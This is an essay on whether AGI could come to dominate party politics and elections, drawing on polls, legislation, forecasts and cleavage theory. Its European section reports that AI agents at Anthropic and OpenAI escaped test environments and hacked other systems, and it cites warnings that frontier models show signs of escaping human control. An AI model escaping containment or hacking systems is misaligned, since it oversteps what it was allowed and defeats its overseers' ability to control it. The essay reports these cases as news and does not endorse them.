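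Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed a moratorium on data centres for reasons that have little to do with AGI. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion says she talks about AI as a bubble, a source of deepfakes and a tool for deporting immigrants, and treats it mainly as part of the problem of corporate power. Her co-sponsor, Bernie Sanders, often talks about human extinction from AI. Politicians can thus support a measure that would slow AGI without thinking AGI is likely, so it is risky to infer their priorities from the bills they sponsor.

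Trump changed his tone on AI several times in the autumn. On 14 September he dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. By early November he was telling reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Someone who believed that AI was the central issue of the time would probably have a steadier view of it.

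### The American government

Trump's administration did more about advanced AI in the last four months of 2026 than those remarks suggest. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, and on 4 October Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

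The accord's name is misleading. According to *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI, without changing the legal definition. Searching for that phrase will therefore be a poor way to measure the government's interest in superintelligence. Its use will jump in October 2026, but much of that increase will come from references to routine AI, such as software for processing forms.

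Outside auditors could strongly affect who controls AGI, especially if they can see models before release. But the companies will do most of the work, the commitments are voluntary, and the government hasn't had to give up anything else to get them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon took more effort, but it concerned only one supplier's contract.

In the same months the government was fighting a war and trying to bring down the cost of living. The Economist/YouGov survey from late November is a crude guide to what else was happening, since pollsters follow the news rather than the government's agenda. It included questions about a meeting between Trump and the leaders of China and Russia, spending on the war in Iran, tariffs, NATO and a possible nuclear agreement. More than twenty questions about foreign affairs came before the first one about AI, which was number 39. If the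 government had been preoccupied with AGI, the questionnaire would surely have been different.

Congress could become more interested in AI in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The firm advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in predicting this, and voters have asked for lower prices and an end to the war. But some committees can hold hearings on AI while others debate prices.

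According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Many more hearings, the passage of a bill on training advanced models and funding for staff to enforce it would together be good evidence that AGI was taking over part of the agenda. Hearings alone would be much weaker evidence, because they are easy to hold and legislators like the publicity.

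### Europe and China

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law, is dealing more directly with how companies develop AI. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*).

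Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think an exemption for research means the Commission has no authority over the tests. If they're right, Europe can regulate what companies sell there but has little control over the stage at which someone would create AGI.

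Even so, the investigations are a small part of the Commission's work, and a specialist office can pursue two American companies for years while national leaders discuss other matters. The Commission has more than 30,000 staff, and in 2026 it was also negotiating the EU's next seven-year budget, helping to pay for Ukraine's defence and arguing with the United States about trade.

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to retirement, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt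 Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

In a speech to the 2026 World AI Conference, quoted in the LessWrong post, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control. China's leaders therefore seem to take the creation and control of AGI at least as seriously as American leaders do, and they don't need voters to raise the issue first.

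Chinese leaders' other actions suggest that they don't put AGI above everything else. China's plans through 2030 rely on AI to make its industries more productive, but they give at least as much space to technological independence, domestic demand and the armed forces. A government that thought AGI overrode every other issue would be unlikely to push AI into as many factories as possible before deciding how to control it. Chinese leaders may worry about superintelligence and expect factory software to be harmless, but in that case they are treating AI as several separate issues, as other governments do.

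### Opinion and missing figures outside the United States

In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. In much of the world, people seem more interested in getting access to existing AI than in whether to build godlike machines, the question De Garis and Faggella both expected to cause conflict.

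How excited or nervous people are about AI doesn't show how they rank it against jobs or crime, and most countries lack figures on that ranking. Many international surveys use a fixed list of worries, which may leave AI out. In China the party restricts independent polling on political priorities, so outsiders know far more about what the country's leaders say than about what its citizens want them to do.

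The gap matters because the United States may be unusual. It has most of the leading AI companies, more data centres than any other country, and elections in which those companies spend heavily. If AI still ranks far below the economy there, it probably ranks low in most democracies too. A poorer country whose call centres closed because of AI could be an exception, but the existing surveys might take years to show this.

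### Forecasts for 2028

Chris McGuire, who studies technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He admits that this probably sounds absurd to most Americans, since AI played no part in the 2024 election. He argues that AI is already unpopular, with 26% of voters feeling positive about it and 46% negative, and that it's about to affect them personally. He expects AI to cause job losses, provide powerful hacking tools and help people who want to build biological weapons. He also thinks governments will use it to monitor citizens and fight wars.

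McGuire supports this with two studies which found that the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, he calculates, the best models in November 2028 will be 250 times more capable than those he was writing about. The arithmetic is right, since eight doublings take 32 months and multiply a number by 256. But a model could improve 250-fold on some test without much changing voters' jobs, rents or hospitals. Companies take time to reorganise around new technology, as Narayanan argues, and voters usually react to what has happened to them.

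His forecast also concerns "AI policy", which includes unemployment, surveillance and chip exports to China. He rejects a "draconian pause" and wants regulation that would keep the United States ahead. If layoffs made AI the top issue in 2028, his forecast would be right even if the parties argued only about who should compensate people who lost their jobs.

Seth Herd's LessWrong post makes a more modest forecast. Herd believes that AI could kill everyone and wants people to elect a president, from either party, who shares that concern. He expects nominees to sound cautious about AI in the general election whatever they believe, so he thinks the real choice will come in the primaries. When challenged, he conceded that AI probably won't be among the public's top one or two concerns by then. But he said attention is so scattered that AI wouldn't need much to catch up with immigration, which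 he thinks would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire.

The reader who challenged him had quoted a poll in which about a third of voters put the economy first, 9% the way government is run, and 7% immigration. AI didn't appear in it. He expects job losses to turn into an argument about immigration and work visas, and he expects hacking to affect few people directly. He also warned another commenter that American politicians have met countless groups who each believe their issue is the greatest threat to life and liberty, and that successful politicians have learned to ignore them.

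This last point describes well how AI campaigners look to a busy senator, but it doesn't show that they're wrong. Herd's reply on AI's low salience was that public opinion can change suddenly, as it did just before the Covid-19 lockdowns.

The share of Americans naming AI would have to grow about 50-fold, from the 0.6% recorded for computers and technology at the end of 2025, to match the 30% who named government and poor leadership in September 2026. If it grew steadily until the election, it would have to double about every six months. Attention is more likely to jump than to grow steadily, so McGuire could be right even if the share stayed tiny throughout 2027. Something would then have to cause the jump, most plausibly a sharp rise in unemployment that people clearly blamed on AI, or an attack that cut off power or money for weeks.

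Herd's forecast is more modest. It would be mostly right if, by the end of 2027, around 7% of voters named AI as their top issue and serious candidates in both parties had hired advisers who worried about losing control of it. The Metaculus forecasters expected AI and computers to reach a slightly higher share by January 2028. The sceptical reader would be right if AI was still missing from lists of voters' top issues during the primaries and candidates mentioned it only as an example of corporate greed or Chinese aggression.

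Much also depends on who runs. A third contributor to the discussion cites the betting market Kalshi, which puts the chance of becoming the next president at 22% for J. D. Vance, 13% each for Ocasio-Cortez and Marco Rubio, 11% for Jon Ossoff and 9% for Gavin Newsom. Vance has read *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which superintelligence arrives quickly, and thinks AI will be very important, but he has tended to dismiss concerns about safety. Rubio has said almost nothing about AI. A contest between Vance and Ocasio-Cortez would give voters a real choice about how fast to build AI, even if they had not asked for one. Rubio and Newsom could easily spend the whole campaign on prices and China.

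## Which sides would form

AGI could dominate party conflict for long only if voters sorted themselves into camps and stayed in them. A single election between a candidate who wants to speed AI up and one who wants to slow it down might change the parties very little. Political scientists call a lasting division between voters a cleavage if it rests on social groups, a shared identity and organisations.

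### How lasting divisions form

*Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (Lipset and Rokkan, 1967) traced Western Europe's parties to upheavals that changed how whole populations lived. *Cleavage Theory* (Marks, 2021) lists these upheavals as the building of national states, the spread of Protestantism and the industrial revolution. Each left large groups with opposing interests, such as workers and employers, and these divisions, or cleavages, lasted long after the events that caused them. Lipset and Rokkan thought the party systems of the 1960s still mostly reflected the cleavages of the 1920s. *Party systems and voter alignments* (2017) notes that others call this the "freezing hypothesis".

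In 1990 Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair specified that a cleavage requires a social group, values and beliefs that give the group an identity, and organisations such as unions or churches (Hooghe and Marks 2024, *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*). These elements strengthen one another. For example, a union recruits factory workers, persuades them that they have common interests and backs a party that promises to serve those interests. The party's laws then make it easier to recruit more workers. According to Kriesi (2010), Bartolini thinks a division with only two of the three elements should have a different name.

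A political cleavage usually takes generations to form. If someone builds AGI within a few years, there won't be time for one to form around whether to build it, though one could still form around who controls it.

*Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson's book about race in American politics, describes a faster route, in which a new issue divides existing parties. In 1964 a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act. But the Republican candidate for president that year, Barry Goldwater, had voted against it, and his Democratic opponent, Lyndon Johnson, had signed it. Politicians and activists in the two parties moved apart on race, voters noticed, and over the following years the parties' supporters came to differ too. Carmines and Stimson thought few issues get this far, because politicians have to take clearly different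 positions, and voters have to see the difference and care about it.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expected new parties to form around three camps. One camp, the Cosmists, would build artilects, his term for godlike machines. They think that an eighty-year human life is puny in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and that people should create something able to explore and understand that universe. Most of them aren't religious, but de Garis thinks the project would give them the awe that others find in religion. They would see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being.

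He also lists curiosity, economic momentum and military rivalry among the Cosmists' arguments. These are mostly reasons to expect people to build artilects, and someone horrified by the idea could accept all of them.

The Terrans, named after the Earth, would try to stop the Cosmists. They mainly fear that artilects would come to see people as pests and exterminate them. They also think nobody could predict how such complex machines would behave, and they can't bear the thought of their children turning into something alien. Their best argument is that the Cosmists would be risking everyone's lives without consent. Others might let the Cosmists go ahead if they were risking only their own.

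The Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. Some of them think this would end the conflict, because if everyone became an artilect, no humans would be left for artilects to threaten. De Garis expects the added components to process far more information than the original brain, so the Terrans would see an advanced Cyborg as just another artilect and would not be reassured. The more Cyborgs people saw around them, the sooner the Terrans would feel they had to act.

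### From division to war

In this scenario, the Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than letting billions of people die. They plan to seize the world government and purge their opponents before anyone builds an artilect. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves.

Even if people should decide such things by counting deaths, the calculation depends heavily on whether the Cosmists fight back. A purge that met no resistance and killed 5 million people would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of artilects killing all 8 billion people by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If the purge started a war that killed 2 billion people, it would have to lower that chance by more than 25 percentage points. De Garis predicts that the war will kill billions, so Terrans who believed his whole forecast would have a strong reason not to start it.

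It's also unclear who would fight for the Terrans. De Garis says Cosmism will be entrenched in the American and Chinese defence departments, so the Terrans would have to defeat the world's strongest armed forces. And if there were a world government for them to seize, it would presumably have ended much of the rivalry that made those departments Cosmist.

The weakest step is the assumption that people who disagree this deeply will form two hostile populations. Civil wars usually need an armed group that controls some territory, as the slaveholding states did in 1861, but Cosmists and Terrans would live on the same streets. De Garis also noticed that most people in his audiences were, like him, torn between awe and horror. An evenly split vote can mean that nearly everyone is undecided, rather than that voters are passionately divided, and undecided people are unlikely to start a war. Small-scale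 violence is much easier to imagine, because a few people could assassinate an executive or burn down a factory without a mass movement behind them.

### Up and down

Some futurists expected one new axis to replace left and right. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas traces this idea to F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030. His 1973 manifesto *Upwingers* argued that left and right both accept the basic human situation and only try to improve life within it. "Up-wingers" would accept no limit as permanent, including death. By this standard, socialists, liberals and conservatives are all "down".

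In *The Proactionary Imperative*, Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska turned the idea into a choice between present-day policies. Their up-wingers are willing to take risks with new technology to enhance people, while their down-wingers are cautious and concerned about the environment.

The axis describes a disagreement that left and right miss. Thomas notes that early enthusiasts for transforming humanity included the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, and that later ones have included libertarians and social democrats. But Thomas, who sides with the down-wingers, rejects the idea that technology can end political disagreement. If a drug doubled human lifespans, left and right would immediately argue in familiar ways about who could have it and who would pay. Thomas also thinks up-wing ideas have become closely linked with Trump's movement through technology billionaires,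 so the new axis may be joining the old one instead of replacing it.

People are also unlikely to adopt "Down" as an identity. Thomas admits that the people it describes rarely call themselves that, and a farmer who opposes a data centre and a philosopher who rejects human mastery of nature have few reasons to see each other as allies.

### Faggella's matrix

Faggella's three-by-three grid, which London Futurists calls the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, separates the future people want from the methods they would accept. The up and down axis combines the two. Faggella considers the choice of future more important. In Emerj's *Introducing 'The Trajectory'*, he calls arguments over whether to speed up or slow down "minor disagreements" compared with the question of what people are developing AI for.

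People who want opposite futures could support the same ban on superintelligence, so it helps to distinguish ends from means. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by force if necessary, but they also hope that people will eventually make themselves much more intelligent. On ends, they are closer to FM-2030 than to most environmentalists. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, also wants strict limits on AI, but he has campaigned for years against any attempt to turn people into something else.

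Faggella wants AI to succeed humanity and has written about how countries could govern that process together. Some self-described accelerationists want much the same future but would leave it to open competition. So people can agree on the end but disagree about the means, or the reverse.

Faggella is probably wrong that disputes about speed are minor, at least in politics. A legislature can vote this year on whether to pause AI development, but it has no obvious way to vote on what kind of minds should exist in a thousand years. So voters are likely to divide over means first, and their coalitions will include people who disagree about ends.

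### The coalitions of 2026

In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts six factions in American AI politics: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. None corresponds to a whole party.

Populists form the most surprising coalition. On 15 September Bannon and Bernie Sanders appeared at the same summit in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes AI as scrambling traditional alliances. Bannon has also sided with progressive Democrats over restrictions on data centres. He has put aside disagreements over issues such as immigration because he believes AI is the "defining issue" of the future, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*.

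If many of Bannon's followers did the same, it would be good evidence of a realignment. But he and Sanders agree much more about the danger than about what to do, as Grasaas-Stavenes (2026) stresses in *Bernie Sanders og Steve Bannon har en felles fiende*, an article in the Norwegian newspaper *Klassekampen*. That needn't prevent an alliance. Lipset and Rokkan observed that most large parties are collections of groups that disagree about a great deal but dislike the other side more. A harder problem for the populists is that Sanders's and Bannon's supporters mostly dislike each other's parties more than they dislike AI companies. In the midterms, most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted for Republicans.

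The left-wing populists also have mixed motives for taking up AI. In an earlier version of the guide, Gage wrote that this faction is defined by its answer to "who has power?", while the others are defined by their answer to "what is AI?" Its members use worries about surveillance and lost jobs to recruit people to a campaign against concentrated wealth. Some of them doubt that they should be campaigning for a moratorium on data centres.

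The coalition for speed includes investors, AI companies and people who worry about China. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman together gave $75 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. The network argues that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should override state laws. Some Democrats share part of this view. Third Way, which is close to the party's centre, concluded in 2025 that building superintelligence is risky but letting China build it first is riskier.

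Leading the Future has one group to support Democrats and another to support Republicans. An industry that wants friendly laws has good reason to support both parties, because if it relied on one, it would lose its influence whenever that party lost. The industry's money therefore tends to keep AI from becoming a dispute between the parties, though it also draws attention to AI.

Safety advocates want to prevent AI from escaping human control, and many of them work or have worked at AI companies. Gage reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, of which $44.4 million came from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the Tech Right. Safety and populist groups can cooperate against a candidate even if they mean different things by "safety". Safety advocates use the word to mean preventing extinction, while others use it to mean preventing discrimination.

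Some critics of AI would refuse to join any side in a dispute about AGI. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, takes the long-term risks of powerful AI seriously but thinks talk of superintelligence makes it harder to govern AI well (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). The more people share this view, the harder it will be to organise politics around creating AGI.

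### People who would welcome successors

The closest match to de Garis's Cosmists is a small group, called successionists, who think AI should replace humanity. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox, which says they see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if people went extinct. Torres argues that many more people in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds, and that they reject successionism because they want to live in that future themselves. This larger group is close to de Garis's Cyborgs. Torres, like de Garis's Terrans, sees both groups as a threat to ordinary human beings.

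Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor" that would be more capable and have more moral value than all of humanity. He expects people to fade out fairly soon after AGI arrives and thinks the important question is how, Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. Shapiro (2026), who no longer shares such views, describes their supporters as a small but growing group in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*.

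In October Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, though Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to people afterwards.

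More people may accept rule by AI than would welcome extinction. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control of its future. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports this. Williams cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handoverism.

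That estimate is shaky. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes conversations held during three weeks in San Francisco. It opens with the remarks of an AI developer who said that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". He saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. People who are resigned to such rule don't necessarily support it, and might even vote to stop it if that seemed possible.

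De Garis expected about half of humanity to be Cosmists. In 2026, most people who want to build advanced AI quickly want medicines, profits or an advantage over China, and many would be appalled by the idea of AI succeeding humanity. The few who do want that matter mainly because some of them work on AI. They could also help unite their opponents, since Williams and Teslo both describe handing over control to AI as very unpopular with the public. Accusing a rival politician of wanting to replace humanity would be an effective attack, whether or not the accusation was true.

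### What could hold a side together

The table shows how far each coalition meets Bartolini and Mair's conditions.

| Coalition | Social group | Shared identity | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populists who want limits | Many unconnected groups | Strong, but separate on left and right | Unions, local campaigns, factions in both parties |
| Industry and national-security groups | Investors, executives and officials | Weak outside the industry | Companies, think tanks, super PACs |
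| Safety advocates | Mostly graduates, many in technology | Fairly strong | Institutes, online forums, super PACs |
| Supporters of AI successors | A few people in technology | Strong among a small number | Almost none |

The populists have far more potential voters than the other sides but no single social group as a base, though occupation might provide one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who can picture self-driving trucks running up and down his motorway all day and night. Drivers already have a union, the Teamsters, which has campaigned for laws to keep human drivers in trucks. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI.

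But unions represent only about a tenth of American workers, and AI threatens people who have never had much in common. Factory workers in 1900 shared workplaces and neighbourhoods, whereas a truck driver and a junior lawyer might both lose their jobs to AI without ever meeting. And the drivers and writers want to limit how employers use AI, which they can do without taking any position on AGI.

Existing loyalties would also make it harder for new sides to form. *Cleavage formation in the 21st century*, based on surveys in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, finds that a newer cleavage has already formed in those countries. Roughly, it divides people who favour openness and equal treatment for everyone from people who put their own nation and traditions first. Graduates tend to be on the open side. If AI took the jobs of both graduates and drivers, people on both sides of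 this cleavage would share a grievance, but they would have to set aside identities they already hold to act on it together.

Age is a less likely basis for political sides. Young people may have to compete with AI for their first jobs, and old people may care more about their pensions and medical treatment. But people change age groups as they get older, and parents usually want their children to have work. Pensioners' parties have won seats in several countries but have not reorganised politics in any of them.

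A conflict over who owns AI wealth would be closest to de Garis's comparison with capital. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares, so if AI moved most income from wages to shares, the two sides would be easy to identify, though very unequal in size. But this would be an old conflict with higher stakes. The left already wants to tax owners and the right already objects, and neither would have to decide whether AGI should exist. Many workers also own some shares through a pension fund, so a company that eliminated their jobs could also increase their savings.

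Religious groups would have a great advantage in forming a side because their organisations and identities already exist. A church teaching that only God may create minds could bring millions of people into the dispute within a year. When Pope Leo XIV explained his choice of name in 2025, he compared AI to the industrial revolution and said it raised new challenges for human dignity and labour.

But believers can end up on opposite sides. According to Lindsay, Peter Thiel, an investor and a Christian, argues that fear of AGI could lead to a global tyranny, which he associates with the Antichrist. Thiel has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the role. Bannon, a Catholic, wants the restrictions that Thiel fears. Religion could define the sides only if the churches agreed with one another much more than these two men do.

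### Whether views on AI follow party lines

How the public divides over AI depends on what pollsters ask. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that about 8 in 10 Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that people in both parties worry about AI and that few people think either party is better at handling it.

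Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious the danger is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, if we guessed that everyone who gave this answer was a Democrat and everyone else a Republican, we would be right 62% of the time. That is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, but far below the 90% that would suggest AI was close to deciding the vote.

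The gap between the parties might also reflect how much each trusts Trump. People tend to worry more about a danger when they don't trust the president to deal with it, so the parties' answers could reverse under a Democratic president. If they did, AI would hardly count as a cleavage.

Competition with China divides people more reliably. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to stay ahead. This dispute is about creating AGI, and it fits how the parties have often argued about defence. If the parties take sides on AGI, the most likely division is between Republicans who stress the race with China and Democrats who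 stress control.

In 2026, two polls a week apart disagreed about which party voters preferred on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a poll by the New York Times and Siena, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. Differences in wording or sampling might explain this, but results also tend to vary when people have no settled view. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, found it striking that no party had made standing up to the technology companies its own issue. By Carmines and Stimson's account, AI was still at the stage before politicians take clearly opposing positions.

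If parties take opposing positions on AGI, many voters will probably adopt their party's position rather than choose a party based on the issue. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz studied a series of elections and found that people more often adopted the position of a politician they already liked than switched politicians because of an issue.

### If both parties take the same side

The parties could also converge. Because 8 in 10 people want human control, neither party would probably campaign against it, and each could promise both safety and victory over China. AGI might then become what the political scientist Donald Stokes called a valence issue, one where everyone wants the same result and voters judge which party is more likely to deliver it.

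For much of the cold war, almost everyone in the United States thought the Soviet threat important, and both parties opposed communism. In 1960 John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans for letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, a gap that turned out not to exist. He was offering to pursue the same aim more competently. A candidate in 2028 could likewise accuse the other party of letting China get ahead in AGI, and might win because of it. AGI would then have helped decide the election, but we would still be almost unable to predict how people voted from whether they wanted it built.

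Voters could judge politicians on how competently they handle AI without choosing between distinct policies. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Some of them wanted tighter rules, but others may just have disliked him or thought his policy kept changing. After an AI disaster, the public could vote out whichever party was in office and elect another with nearly the same plans.

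If both parties favoured developing AI quickly, the 64% of Americans who think it is developing too fast would have no major party representing them on the issue. They would probably turn to primaries, because a new party that won a tenth of the vote everywhere might not win a single seat in Congress. The main conflict over AGI would then be within the parties, between Bannon's supporters and Thiel's in the Republican Party, or between Sanders's and Third Way's in the Democratic Party.

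In countries with proportional representation, a new party is more realistic. West Germany's main parties all supported nuclear power in the early 1970s. Its opponents came largely from a growing group of young, educated people, many of whom worked in public services. They identified strongly as environmentalists and had organised through local protest groups. They helped to found the Greens, who entered parliament in 1983 with 5.6% of the vote. Germany closed its last reactors forty years later. The Greens met all three conditions for a cleavage. A party opposed to AGI might do the same, but only if AGI took a very long time to build.

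## What dominance would do to elections, consent and the rest of the policy agenda

A party that won power by opposing AGI would also have to run schools, set taxes and decide where people could build houses. If voters had chosen it only for its position on AGI, the result would be poor evidence of what they wanted on anything else.

### What a single-issue election decides

Suppose 55 of 100 voters want AGI restricted, and everyone votes on that question alone. The party that promises restrictions wins by 55 to 45. It also has a housing policy, which 20 of its own voters and 10 of the other party's voters support. The new government enacts the policy, although only 30 of the 100 voters want it.

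Governments often claim a mandate, meaning that voters authorised their whole programme by electing them. This government has a mandate to restrict AGI but not to carry out its housing policy, which 70 voters oppose. The claim has practical effects in Britain, where by convention the House of Lords doesn't vote down a bill that carries out a promise in the winning party's manifesto. A vote about AGI could therefore make the housing bill easier to pass.

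All elections have this problem to some degree, because people usually have only one vote to express many opinions. Normally, though, a party loses some support for each unpopular policy, and enough of them will lose it the election. When everyone votes only on AGI, unpopular policies no longer lose votes, so the party would still win by 55 to 45 even if nobody supported its housing policy.

Competition could restore the check. If the rival party also promised to restrict AGI, housing would decide the election, and the rival would win by 70 to 30. But the rival's 45 original supporters might refuse to vote for it. If they all stayed at home, it would still win by 35 to 20. If they started their own party, the vote would split 45 to 35 to 20. In a system where the largest party wins, the new party would then take power and oppose restrictions against the wishes of 55 voters. Fear of that result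 could keep voters who want restrictions loyal to the original party, even if they dislike its housing policy.

Even the mandate on AGI might be unclear. Of the 55 voters, 25 might want a complete ban and 30 might want companies to apply for licences. A government that imposed a ban would be doing what a quarter of all voters had asked for.

Elections also let people punish a government for incompetence or corruption, which they can't do if they are voting only on AGI. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found in 2020 that only a small share of Americans would desert their party's candidate for behaving undemocratically. If voters thought the other party might get everyone killed, they would probably forgive even more from their own.

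### When a defeat might be permanent

People accept losing an election partly because they can win the next one. With AGI, winning the next one may not help. A new government can quickly lift restrictions on AGI, but if a government permits AGI and people lose control of it, no later election can reverse the decision. So the side that wants restrictions has to keep winning, because a single loss may be irreversible. If it had an 80% chance of winning each election, independently of the others, its chance of winning five in a row would be only 33% (0.8⁵).

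Supporters of restrictions on AGI have good reason to put them in a constitution or a treaty, where the next government can't easily remove them. Constitutions already protect some things, such as freedom of religion, from ordinary majorities. But a voter who opposed the restrictions would see the side that had just won taking the question away from the electorate.

The other side could also see defeat as permanent. Someone who expects China to build AGI if the United States doesn't may believe that a four-year pause would decide who rules the world. Someone with a fatal illness may see AGI as the only hope of a cure in time.

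### Voting on AGI separately

In the example, separate votes would solve the housing problem, because the restrictions would pass by 55 to 45 and the housing policy would fail by 70 to 30. Swiss voters can decide national questions this way up to four times a year, without having to change their government.

A referendum on AGI would need to define it, however, and whoever wrote the question could largely decide what the vote achieved. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that every definition depends on a view of what is valuable, so choosing one is a political decision even when it looks technical. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A well-known test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. A ban based on Wozniak's test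 would still let companies build software that could do every office job in the country, provided it had no robot body.

A referendum can also leave much undecided. In the Brexit referendum, people could choose only to leave or remain, and politicians then spent more than three years arguing about what leaving meant. Europe was still an issue in the general elections that followed. A vote to restrict AGI would leave even more to decide, because the limit would need revising as models improved.

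A citizens' assembly can consider details that don't fit on a ballot paper. In 2016 and 2017, Ireland brought together 99 randomly chosen people to hear evidence on abortion, among other subjects. They recommended ending the constitutional ban, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. This let Irish voters decide the issue separately from choosing a government. France's assembly of 150 people on climate policy was less successful. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals without a filter, but he rejected or weakened many of them.

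Parties can also give legislators a free vote, as British parties usually do on abortion and assisted dying. This works well for questions that people can separate from the rest of politics. AGI would be harder to separate, because restricting it might affect the budget, the armed forces and relations with allies. For example, voters could approve a ban on AGI in one referendum and generous pensions in another, even if the government had planned to pay for the pensions by taxing AGI companies.

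### Claims of a threat to survival

Someone who believes that losing one vote could end the human race has little reason to be patient with referendums and assemblies. Political scientists call it securitisation when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*.

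As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, securitisation begins when someone with authority, usually a minister or another member of an elite, declares that an urgent danger threatens the existence of something with a legitimate claim to survive. This is often the state, but it could be a nation, an economy or the planet's climate. An audience, which may be the public or a small group of generals or legislators, then has to accept the claim before the government can take emergency measures that people wouldn't otherwise tolerate. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only a "securitising move".

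The theory treats the declaration as an action because, like saying "I do" at a wedding, it changes what people are allowed to do. Its effect doesn't depend on how large the danger is. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have used terrorism, not road accidents, to justify mass surveillance and wars.

Accounts differ on what AI threatens. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and news media. It distinguishes texts about threats, which name an enemy and call for urgent action, from texts about risks, which recommend precautions that regulators can manage over many years.

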